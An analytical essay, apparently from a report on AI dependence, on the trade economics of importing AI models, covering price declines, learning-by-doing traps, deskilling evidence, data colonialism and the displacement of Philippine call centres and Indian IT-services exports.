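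India's 1991 reform offers a cleaner test because firms did not expect it. After a currency crisis, the government cut average tariffs from over 80 percent in 1990 to 39 percent by 1996 under an International Monetary Fund programme. *Imported Intermediate Inputs and Domestic Product Growth* (Goldberg, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2010) followed 2,927 manufacturers from 1989 to 1997. It checked that industries which later got larger cuts had not already been growing faster or slower than the rest. A 10-point fall in input tariffs led a firm to make 3.2 percent more products. Input tariffs fell by 24 points on average, which implies a 7.7 percent increase, or 31 percent of the observed growth in product ranges. Cheaper inputs were also associated with higher output, productivity and research spending.

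New inputs mattered more than lower prices for existing ones. About two-thirds of the growth in India's imports of intermediate goods between 1987 and 2000 came from products it had not imported in 1987. A firm that lacks an essential component can't make a product at any price, so allowing imports can make whole product lines possible.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that imported technology generally holds firms back, but they reveal less about how a country develops firms able to use it. India had spent four decades building a diversified industry behind high tariffs, and the firms that benefited in 1991 already had factories, engineers and customers. The database covers relatively large companies and doesn't reliably track firms opening and closing, so it could miss small suppliers that foreign components drove out of business. The studies show that a country with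 capable producers can gain a lot from imported inputs, much as Bombay's cotton mills did.

### One agency and one software firm

The effect of an import depends largely on whether it replaces a domestic product or whether domestic producers build on it. An imported compressor does both, since it competes with local compressor makers and improves local refrigerators. Imported AI models can also do both.

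A client of a Lisbon agency that translates English contracts into Portuguese could use a foreign model instead. The most the client will pay the agency is the price of the model plus the cost of checking its work and the expected cost of mistakes. As models improve, checking takes less time and that maximum falls until it no longer covers a translator's wage. The agency may keep the court documents that need a certified translator. It could also use the model for first drafts and charge for checking them. But if its rivals do the same, the price per page falls, and Lisbon needs fewer translators unless people order many more translations.

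A Portuguese firm that sells accounting software to restaurants might use an AI model to write code. Restaurants could not get the same service from the model's provider, because they are paying for up-to-date Portuguese tax rules, a link to the tax office and phone support. If the model cuts a month's work to a week, the firm might also write a version for hairdressers, a market previously too small to repay the cost of development. Indian manufacturers added products for much the same reason, because better inputs raised the profit on a new product above the fixed cost of starting it.

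The software firm could lose its position if the provider starts selling accounting software or restaurants ask a model to write their own. The firm is also dependent in Cardoso and Faletto's sense, even while it grows. An imported compressor keeps working if the supplier stops selling, but an online model does not.

Some sales data suggest that building on models is common. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Half of the use that OpenRouter classifies is programming, and a fifth is other technology work. But its customers are mostly software developers, so the data show little about people who use a chatbot instead of paying a local translator or tutor.

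### Cheaper models and larger bills

AI prices have plunged, although the Prebisch–Singer argument would seem to predict that AI would be expensive. The best models come from a few companies with highly paid engineers, which ought to be able to keep their productivity gains. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

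This favours buyers. If coffee prices stay the same, a country that can buy a thousand such answers with a tonne of coffee in January can buy 13,000 the next January. Its terms of trade for this import improve much faster than commodity prices ever declined.

Competition explains much of the difference. On OpenRouter, a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rival companies take four-fifths of what it loses. Open-weight models also limit what other providers can charge, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), the price of reasoning models fell from 83 times that of other models to about half that of other models within two quarters. So far, AI companies have been more like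 Prebisch's coffee growers than his manufacturers, but that could change if a few of them pulled far ahead.

How much a typical buyer saves is less clear. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of achieving a given score falls 5- to 10-fold each year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much smaller fall in list prices per token, the fragment of text that providers charge for.

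| What the estimate measures | Yearly fall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given score | 92% (13-fold) | Roodman and Bye |
| Price of a given score | 80–90% | *The Price of Progress* |
| Price per token on OpenRouter, for equal capability | 71% | Zhang and colleagues |
| List price per token, for equal capability | 40% | Zhu |
| Average price paid per token on OpenRouter | 17% | Zhang and colleagues |

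The top row tracks the best deal on the market, which many buyers miss. Prices per token can also mislead, because reasoning models use many more tokens for each task. Zhu could not establish that completed tasks of a given quality had become cheaper, but the token counts behind that result all date from the summer of 2026, so they cannot be used to test Epoch AI's estimate. The gap between 71 and 17 percent arises because buyers keep moving to better models, so they get most of the improvement as capability and only some of it as savings.

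AI prices fall because new models offer more for the money. Old models usually keep their original price, and two popular ones became more expensive after launching at a low price, so a buyer who stays with one model saves almost nothing. A ministry that has spent months testing a version may prefer to keep it anyway, but developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months.

Total spending rises when use grows faster than prices fall. If the price drops to a thirteenth and use grows 20-fold, the bill rises 54 percent. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, nearly 14,000-fold. Even if each token had become 13 times cheaper every year, customers' combined bill would have grown about 14-fold. Some of those customers had moved from other sellers, so the whole market grew more slowly, but it did grow. Epoch AI's *Our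 latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing, for training as well as for customers, at $433 million in 2023 and close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Low prices can also deepen dependence. A cheap model is worth using for letters, tax returns and hospital rotas as well as for hard problems, so the country would lose more if its access were cut off. If offices also give up their old methods, the country has worse alternatives to fall back on. A government that tracked only its spending on AI could miss both changes.

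### Is taking data a form of colonialism?

Countries also supply AI companies with data, often without payment. The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that technology companies now appropriate human life, in the form of data, much as colonial powers appropriated land, resources and labour. In their view, this "data colonialism" also turns what belongs to others into raw material for profit, though they do not claim it is equally violent. They wrote mainly about online platforms and tracking, but the argument extends easily to AI models trained on the world's books, websites and conversations.

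The book makes several claims at once, and two questions help separate them. Would the complaint remain if the company were domestic? Would it remain if people had agreed and been paid?

The claim that a country gives away raw data while foreign companies sell back the products is about trade. It is much weaker if the company is domestic, because the profits and skilled jobs then stay at home. It resembles the complaint about exporting cotton and importing cloth, except that data can be copied. A mill in Bombay couldn't use cotton that had been shipped to Lancashire, but Kenyan developers can still train on a Kenyan newspaper archive after an American company has copied it, if they have the computers. The country may have lost a fee, and perhaps the advantage of being the only one with the archive.

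Couldry and Mejias's claim about consent has little to do with whether a company is foreign. They compare online terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who could not understand it. A user in Ohio who clicks "agree" on forty pages of legal text has the same grievance as one in Manila, and moving the company to Manila would not help either of them. They also claim that constant tracking damages people's freedom to form their own lives, an objection that would apply even if users were paid and gave informed agreement.

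Ownership lies between the two. If a community has a right to its recorded songs or medical records, anyone who takes them without permission wrongs it, but a foreign taker may be harder to sue. A national archive can negotiate a licence fee, and a data-protection law can require real consent, even if the country doesn't build its own model. Building one from citizens' private messages would keep the profits at home but would not resolve the complaint about consent.

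## How can buying AI from abroad weaken domestic capacity?

In Indonesia and India, imported inputs helped manufacturers that already had factories, engineers and customers. A country that wants to make the imported good itself has a harder problem, because its firms would improve mainly by producing, and they can't produce much while their customers buy abroad.

### How a temporary setback becomes permanent

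Economists call the improvement that comes from accumulated production experience learning by doing. The American economist Paul Krugman, in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease* (1987), built a model of trade around it. Two countries can make the same range of goods, using only labour. In each industry, output per worker is

*A* = *K*<sup>ε</sup>,

where *K* is the national industry's experience and ε, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly experience raises productivity. Experience is everything the industry has ever produced, plus a fraction δ of everything its foreign rival has produced:

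*K* = *Q*<sub>home</sub> + δ*Q*<sub>foreign</sub>.

Customers buy from the country with the lower labour cost per unit, which is the wage divided by productivity, *A*. Each sale gives that country experience, which makes it harder to beat next time. Krugman compared this process to a river that digs its own bed deeper.

In the model, no firm temporarily sells at a loss to catch up, because the experience it gained would help its domestic competitors as much as itself. This assumption fits AI companies poorly, since they keep much of what they learn secret. Investors have funded years of losses at AI companies in the hope of later profits, and a follower with equally patient investors could also sell at a loss while it tried to catch up.

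Suppose two companies in different countries transcribe court hearings. Wages are their only cost, and each company's unit cost falls by 20 percent every time its cumulative output doubles. The leader's first unit cost 100. After 16 units, its output has doubled four times, so its unit cost is 100 × 0.8<sup>4</sup> = 41. The follower pays half the wages but has made only one unit, so its unit cost is 50. It loses the sale to the leader, along with the experience that would have lowered its cost.

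With two units of experience, the follower's cost would be 40, and it would narrowly win. But suppose its country discovers gas, and gas exports push up the currency by 5 percent for a year. The follower's product now costs foreign customers 42, so they switch to the leader, which makes another 16 units and cuts its cost to 33. When the currency falls back, the follower's cost is still 40, so it can't win the customers back. Krugman's title refers to a real case, the "Dutch disease", in which gas exports raised the value of the Dutch currency and hurt the country's manufacturers.

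A country that loses an industry loses the ability to make that industry's goods, which matters if someone may later withhold them. The loss does not necessarily make the country poorer, because it can buy the goods more cheaply and its workers can make something else. *Trade and Growth Revisited* (Muendler, 2001) describes a model in which the less developed region specialises in slow-growing industries, yet its growth rate can still converge with the other region's.

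### What a follower can learn from the leader

So far δ has been zero, meaning the follower learns nothing from the leader's output. The next table assumes that the follower has one unit of its own experience, that its wages are half the leader's, and that the leader makes every later sale.

| Leader's units | Leader's cost | Follower's cost, δ = 0 | Follower's cost, δ = 5% | Follower's cost, δ = 25% |
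|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 41.4 | 29.8 |
| 64 | 26.2 | 50.0 | 31.5 | 20.1 |
| 256 | 16.8 | 50.0 | 21.5 | 13.0 |

Without spillovers, the follower keeps falling further behind the leader. If it absorbs 5 percent of the leader's experience, it still loses every sale, but its cost never rises more than about 31 percent above the leader's, so a modest subsidy or a fall in its currency could make it competitive again. If it absorbs 25 percent, it wins sales immediately and there is no trap. In the long run, a follower with half the leader's wages escapes the trap if it absorbs more than roughly 12 percent of the leader's experience.

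Low wages help less in AI because developers also have to buy chips, which cost about the same in Lisbon as in San Francisco. A Lisbon developer trying to catch up therefore needs larger spillovers than the example suggests, or a product that foreign companies provide badly.

A lagging country can also overtake the leader by adopting a new method first. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, argue that a leader experienced in the old method may ignore a new one because it works no better at first. A lagging country with lower wages and little experience of the old method has more reason to try the new one, and takes the lead if the new method later proves better. This seems less likely in frontier AI, because the leading companies spend heavily on finding new methods and can move their staff and computers to whatever works.

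### Customers, researchers, feedback and computers

Buying AI from abroad could weaken a country's domestic capacity in several ways, but only if the country has capacity to lose. The evidence shows that most countries never had much.

When customers buy a foreign model, their money does not fund the next domestic one. American AI companies have far more money than those elsewhere. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese total (Fortune, 2026), although the Chinese figure probably leaves out a lot of state funding (The Next Web, 2026). Investors also funded 1,953 new AI companies in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country (Fortune, 2026). These totals don't show that imports destroyed companies elsewhere. Showing that would require finding domestic developers that lost their customers to foreign models and then shrank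 or closed, and few dependent states had a frontier developer in the first place.

Emigration is a clearer case of erosion, because the country loses a trained researcher it already had. *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2026) found that 38.4 percent of the elite-university graduates who moved abroad went to the United States, 7.9 percent to the United Kingdom and 5.2 percent to the United Arab Emirates. In AI, Stanford HAI counts 220,520 leading authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, leaving out China. The Indian news site ThePrint reports that India had the largest net outflow of AI talent that year, at 16.9, compared with 7.1 for Canada and 2.4 for Germany. It gives no unit, so the figures are useful only for ranking the countries.

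Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. These figures imply that the number was still about 55 percent of its 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the fall came in the last year. The chart shows net flows, so some of the fall may reflect more people leaving.

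However, buying foreign AI probably does not cause much of this emigration. A Nigerian researcher moves to California because the laboratories there have better jobs, and those jobs would exist even if no Nigerian bank used the laboratories' models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which leading companies attract talent and funding, which then help them stay ahead. Nigeria could break the cycle with a good laboratory of its own, but the bank's business alone would not pay for one.

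In parts of Africa, the shortage of skilled people began long before there were AI jobs to leave. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes both emigration and a lack of data-centre engineers, network architects and science teachers. It cites a survey by SAP in which 90 percent of African organisations said that a lack of AI expertise was already hurting their business. SAP sells software and training, so it has an interest in this finding. Even if the finding is accurate, it shows only that firms need more experts than they can find, not whether they used to have more.

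Domestic developers may also lose feedback from users. When a Portuguese accountant corrects a foreign model's answer about VAT, the correction may help the provider improve the model. A domestic developer without users has to find such mistakes some other way. But large providers typically promise not to train on business customers' data by default, and a local firm that builds accounting software on a foreign model can still see what its users correct. Providers publish little about how much they learn from users in any one country, so the loss is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how large it is.

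Research also needs computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At the lower rate, a university that can pay for a tenth of a frontier training run today could pay for only an eightieth in three years with the same budget. That would limit the experiments its researchers could run. Rising costs have not ended influential research outside the producer states, however. According to Stanford HAI, European publications received 19.5 percent of all AI citations in 2024, compared with 12.6 percent for American ones. Australia contributed to 14 of that year's 100 most-cited AI publications, up from 2 the year before, though it had no notable model in 2025. The sources of over a third of AI publications are unknown, so the national shares are rough.

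Domestic capacity seems most likely to erode in organisations that used to build their own systems. For example, a tax office might have six people who develop and maintain its fraud-detection software. If it buys a foreign service instead, four of them might leave and the other two manage the contract. Within a few years, the office may have nobody who remembers why the old system treated farm income differently. Tran argues that a country's capacity to learn depends on keeping such knowledge and passing it between institutions, but finds that national AI statistics barely measure what institutions can do with their resources. Such loss is credible, but there is little evidence on how often it happens.

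### Do people lose skills when they rely on AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. After that, the centres performed colonoscopies with or without AI at random, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers compared only those done without AI, and found that doctors detected at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards.

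Random assignment prevented doctors from saving the AI for difficult patients. But it did not determine which patients came before the change and which came after, so other differences between the two periods could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). For example, the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, against 795 in the first, and busier doctors may miss more. The rate also fell further in centres that started with high rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the result as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof.

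A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and was 36.3 percent after its removal. Their rates in the first and last phases were almost identical after adjustment for which doctor did each colonoscopy. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it, and 27.2 percent after its removal.

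The trial had only thirteen doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Still, for both groups, a fall as steep as the Polish one lies just outside the trial's margin of error. The two findings may be compatible. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it, so they may have become less attentive without losing skill.

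Experiments can assign people to use AI or not, though most last only minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Half could ask GPT-5, which already had the answers, but they lost access without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for the others. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by asking it for answers. When the researchers instead selected participants with a test before the AI became available, the gap shrank to 71 percent against 77 percent. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers did worst, at 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people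 without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

Evidence from professional training is also mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. It also reviews a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations (enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile). Most of the gain remained a week later, and the gains were concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

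The evidence over longer periods comes mostly from schools. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months and estimated that adopting AI raised their homework marks but lowered their closed-book exam marks, so a teacher who saw only the homework would have thought they were learning more.

### From a doctor's skill to a country's

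None of these effects depends on where the AI comes from. If Polish doctors became worse at finding adenomas because they relied on software, Polish software would have had the same effect. The studies are therefore evidence about the risk of using AI, which a country that built all its own models would also face.

Relying on a foreign supplier matters when the supply is cut off. In the formula for the cost of a cut-off, lost skill lowers the outside option *o*, which raises that cost. If AI caused the whole fall in adenoma detection in Poland, doctors who lost access to it would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients per thousand than if they had never used it. A hospital could reduce the harm from a cut-off by having its doctors work regularly without AI, which would be much cheaper than developing a national model.

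The studies also measure the wrong people for judging whether a country can build AI. An endoscopist's skill has little to do with training a model, which may depend more on a small group of experts than on the average user. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. The study associates one pattern in their practice records with AI use. That pattern was linked to slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for two leading international contests. Strong programmers may use AI to learn faster, or the contests, which ban AI, may admit only people who kept learning. Either way, a country's average skill could fall while its best programmers continued to improve.

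Losing a skill can also be worth it. If a clerk no longer needs to sort letters by hand and learns to check difficult cases instead, they will do worse on a test of letter sorting even though the office has become more capable.

### How foreign models build capacity

A country could have many engineers who use foreign models well and still lack people who can build a frontier model. An engineer who builds a program on a foreign model learns to test its answers, prepare data and control costs. If the model is open-weight, the engineer can also run it and train it further for a particular use. Many people do this, and according to Stanford HAI, uploads of models to Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. But none of this work gives engineers experience in training a frontier model, which can involve keeping thousands of chips working on one training run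 for two months.

Knowledge also spreads to people who are not customers. Researchers publish methods, and engineers take what they know to new jobs. Developers can also use distillation, in which they ask a strong model many questions and train another model on its answers. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities without its developers having to repeat all the trial and error behind them. Providers generally forbid rivals to do this, but they can't easily tell a rival's questions from a customer's.

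China is good evidence that such spillovers are large. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. The gap is wider on some hard tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test in July 2026 in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. However, the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards.

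China's progress does not show that buying foreign models builds capacity, because the leading American companies do not offer their models there. Chinese developers could therefore learn from American research without losing their home market to American products. They also had plenty of engineers and many more chips than any dependent state. South Korea is a better test, because its companies can buy American models freely. The country still produced five notable models in 2025, so imports do not always shut out domestic developers, though state support helped some of them.

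India shows that the two mechanisms can work at the same time. ThePrint reports that LinkedIn members there list AI skills at three times the global average rate, the highest in the world. But many skilled workers leave India, so some of those AI skills are used elsewhere.

### What data would tell erosion from learning?

Showing that buying AI from abroad weakened a country's capacity first requires a record of what the country could do before it began buying, including how many people had trained, run or tested large models and where they worked. Without that record, a shortage of experts in 2026 could mean either that the country lost them or that it never had them.

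Researchers could compare similar firms that began using foreign models at different times, much as Goldberg and colleagues compared Indian firms facing different tariff cuts. If imports erode capacity, early adopters should employ fewer people who can adapt or train models than comparable firms that waited, and domestic suppliers should lose customers first in the industries that adopted fastest. If firms learn from using imports, early adopters should progress from calling a foreign API to adapting open-weight models and perhaps training their own, and their former employees should start AI companies. Firms that adopt early are often better managed to begin with, so researchers need cases where the timing differed for reasons unrelated to skill, such as a provider opening in one country a year before it opened in a neighbouring one.

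Migration records would have to follow individuals, because a researcher who spends five years at an American laboratory and then returns to Bangalore to start a company counts as a loss in net flow the year they leave and a gain the year they return.

To measure any loss of skills, a hospital or ministry could test its staff without AI before introducing it and every year afterwards, and compare their results with those of a similar office that has not yet adopted it. It could also switch the service off for a day and measure how much work staff get done.

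## Is imported AI displacing the services that countries export?

Foreign AI can also take work from a country's exporters. A bank in Ohio might use a call centre in Manila because wages are lower there. If an American model can answer the bank's customers for less, the bank may stop buying from Manila, even if nobody in the Philippines uses AI. The closest present-day parallel is to Indian hand-woven cloth, which sold abroad because Indian wages were low, until British machines could make cloth for less. One difference is that Bombay's mills opened decades after Lancashire's, while the Manila call centre can start using the model as soon as the bank does.

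### Why poorer countries turned to services

Britain, Japan and South Korea grew rich while workers moved from farms into factories. In 2016 the economist Dani Rodrik showed that many countries now start to lose factory jobs before they get rich, which he called "premature deindustrialization". Manufacturing's share of employment in these countries peaks at a lower level and a lower income than it did in the countries that industrialised first. According to *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), Rodrik's evidence points to both globalisation and labour-saving technology as causes.

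Exported services seemed to offer a way round this problem. A barber's sales depend on what the neighbours earn, but a call centre can sell worldwide, as a factory does, without needing a port or a steel supplier. The number of such jobs was always limited, though. India's technology industry employs about 6 million people, roughly 1 percent of the country's workers. Economists have begun to ask whether these jobs will disappear early too. In the title of a 2024 World Bank paper, Yan Liu asks whether generative AI could bring "premature de-professionalization".

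### Fewer call-centre workers worldwide, more in the Philippines

Call centres worldwide employ 5.3 percent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

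In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to move in line with other office work. After ChatGPT's launch, it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general slump therefore probably doesn't explain the change, but the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in customer service, such as people using apps instead of phoning.

Contact-centre and business-process companies in the Philippines are still hiring, and added about 60,000 workers in 2025 for a total of 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). South Africa's outsourcing industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in 2025/26, according to Mzekandaba's *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (2026).

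These figures are compatible because a shrinking industry can still move to cheaper countries. Suppose the world had 10 million call-centre workers, 1.6 million of them in the Philippines. If the total fell by 5.3 percent while the Philippines added 60,000, other countries would lose 590,000 jobs, or 7 percent of theirs. The real figures also cover different periods and kinds of work.

AI may even encourage offshoring by lowering language barriers. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an early translation tool on eBay raised exports by 17.5 percent. But AI also reduces the labour needed for each call. In a 2025 study cited by The Straits Times, support staff with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour. At that rate, a call centre would need 13 percent fewer staff hours for the same workload, and would hire more people only if clients ordered over 15 percent more work.

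The Philippine industry association has cut its forecast for jobs by 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, compared with 1.9 million in 2025. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) points to automation and to clients who pay for results instead of hours. However, the association also cut its revenue forecast from $59 billion to between $43.3 and $50.5 billion (Quiambao, 2026, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*). Both forecasts fell by 14 to 27 percent, so expected revenue per worker is still about $23,500. The association therefore seems to expect less business than before, rather than fewer workers for the same business. AI could be one reason, but the original target may have been too high, and American proposals to discourage offshoring could deter clients.

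Headcounts can also miss lost work. Philippine employers may put staff on "floating status", which suspends their work for up to six months without ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people.

Call-centre workers who change jobs rarely move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of workers who moved went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Revelio Labs cites an International Labour Organization (ILO) paper which found that the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in lower-income countries, but many are entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a start in work.

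### Indian software companies are growing slowly

India's technology industry is much larger, and it too is still adding staff. Nasscom, the industry's trade association, estimates that revenue rose from $297 billion in the year to March 2025 to $315 billion the next year, and employment from 5.82 million to 5.95 million, according to DQIndia's *Nasscom outlook*. Revenue per worker rose by 3.7 percent, from about $51,000 to $53,000, before adjusting for inflation. Exports made up $246 billion of the $315 billion, according to Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling*.

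The largest software-services companies have done less well. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, reports these results for July to September 2026:

| Company | Revenue growth over a year | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | 2.8% | 24% |
| Infosys | 1.5% | 21% |
| HCLTech | 2.6% | 18.2% |
| Wipro | 0.6% | 16.5% |
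| Tech Mahindra | 7.2% | 14.8% |

*India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) reports that these five companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025. The 2025 figure was low mainly because TCS laid off nearly 20,000 people, so the increase is not clear evidence of a recovery. Without those layoffs, the five might have added up to 23,000 that year, more than in 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* also reports that, according to Nasscom's president, companies are hiring far fewer people straight from university.

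AI seems to be holding down revenue by lowering prices. BNP Paribas analysed 15 Indian companies and found that clients were demanding a share of the productivity gains from AI, according to IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). HCLTech speaks of "AI-related deflation". Its advanced AI business grew by 78 percent to $219 million in the quarter while the company as a whole grew by 2.6 percent, so the rest of its business grew by less than 2.6 percent or shrank. AI is not the only cause of slow growth. ICRA, an Indian rating agency, also blames weak demand, and the companies it follows grew by only 3.6 percent in the year to March 2025.

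### Who gains when TCS sells Claude?

In June 2026 TCS, India's largest software-services exporter, formed a partnership with Anthropic. TCS will license Claude for 50,000 employees, get early access to new models and sell Claude-based services jointly with Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) gives insurance claims and bank lending as examples of where these services could be used, and calls India its second-largest market. Investors had seen Anthropic as a threat to companies like TCS, and Indian software-services firms lost over $62.8 billion in market value in February, partly because Anthropic had launched an AI agent, according to Reuters' *India's TCS partners with Anthropic to drive enterprise AI scaling* (2026).

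The companies' announcements contain no prices, but a hypothetical contract shows how the money could move. Suppose a British insurer pays an Indian company $10 million a year to handle claims. The company spends $7.6 million on Indian wages and keeps $2.4 million, the same 24 percent margin as TCS. With an American model, it needs half the staff and pays $0.8 million in fees, which saves $3 million. How much of that saving it keeps depends on the price it can now charge.

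| $ million a year | Before AI | Price stays the same | Client gets the whole saving | Margin stays at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Indian wages | 7.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Fees to the US provider | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Indian company's profit | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Total income in India | 10.0 | 9.2 | 6.2 | 5.3 |

A steady profit margin can therefore hide a large loss to the country. In the last column, the company reports the same margin although India earns barely half as much from the contract. If the remaining staff win higher pay, money moves from profit to wages and India's total stays the same. To recover its income, India would need to sell 9 percent more work if the price stayed the same, about 60 percent more if the client got the whole saving, and 90 percent more if the margin stayed at 24 percent. Restoring the number of jobs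 would take twice as much work in every case.

The slow revenue growth and the clients' demands suggest Indian companies are closer to the last two columns than to the second. But AI has not halved their staff, and lower prices could still bring in work that clients could not afford before.

### When the winners live in another country

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could leave whole countries worse off. Developing countries mostly export labour and natural resources, which they have in abundance. If AI lets the rest of the world produce as much with less of both, those exports lose value relative to imports.

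According to Korinek and Stiglitz, labour-saving technology raises wages if employers want more labour than before at the old wage, and lowers them if employers want less. In the insurance example, each contract needs half as many people, so wages would tend to fall unless orders at least doubled.

Within one country, a government can tax the winners from new technology and compensate the losers. The Philippine government can't do this if call-centre workers in Manila lose their jobs and the gains go to shareholders in California and a bank in Ohio. Korinek and Stiglitz also expect digital markets to produce a few "superstar" companies that serve the whole world. So far, this prediction fits the small number of companies making the leading models better than it fits prices, which competition has pushed down quickly. Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before ChatGPT and stressed how uncertain AI's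 effects were. They also thought some developing countries, such as China, might gain because those countries no longer relied on cheap labour.

Later estimates of AI's effects on rich and poor countries mostly describe what could happen. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research from the International Monetary Fund and the ILO suggesting that poorer countries may have fewer jobs exposed to automation, but also less of the infrastructure needed to benefit from AI. A job is exposed if AI could do some of its tasks, whether or not anyone has lost it. Measured effects are smaller so far. According to The Straits Times, an ILO review in June 2026 concluded that large-scale displacement was still limited.

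*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models what might happen to displaced workers. In the model, where AI is a close substitute for workers, exporters replace staff with imported AI, and some of those workers move into informal work, such as street selling. The country's spending on imported AI falls because the price drops faster than use grows. This may be too optimistic, since use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, has grown faster than prices have fallen.

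### What foreign ownership adds

Workers could lose these jobs to a domestic model just as easily. If an Indian company had built the model in the insurance example, wages would still fall by $3.8 million. The $0.8 million in fees would stay in India, apart from what the developer spent on foreign chips and cloud services. If the client gets the whole saving, those fees are about a fifth of India's loss. Keeping AI out would not protect the jobs, because the insurer could use Claude itself or hire a Philippine company that uses it.

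Fees could become much larger, though, if providers gained more bargaining power. In Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, a provider and a buyer bargain over the saving from using AI. If a task costs *h* when people do it and *c* when the provider's AI does it, the price before tax is

*P* = *c* + *s*(*h* − *c*),

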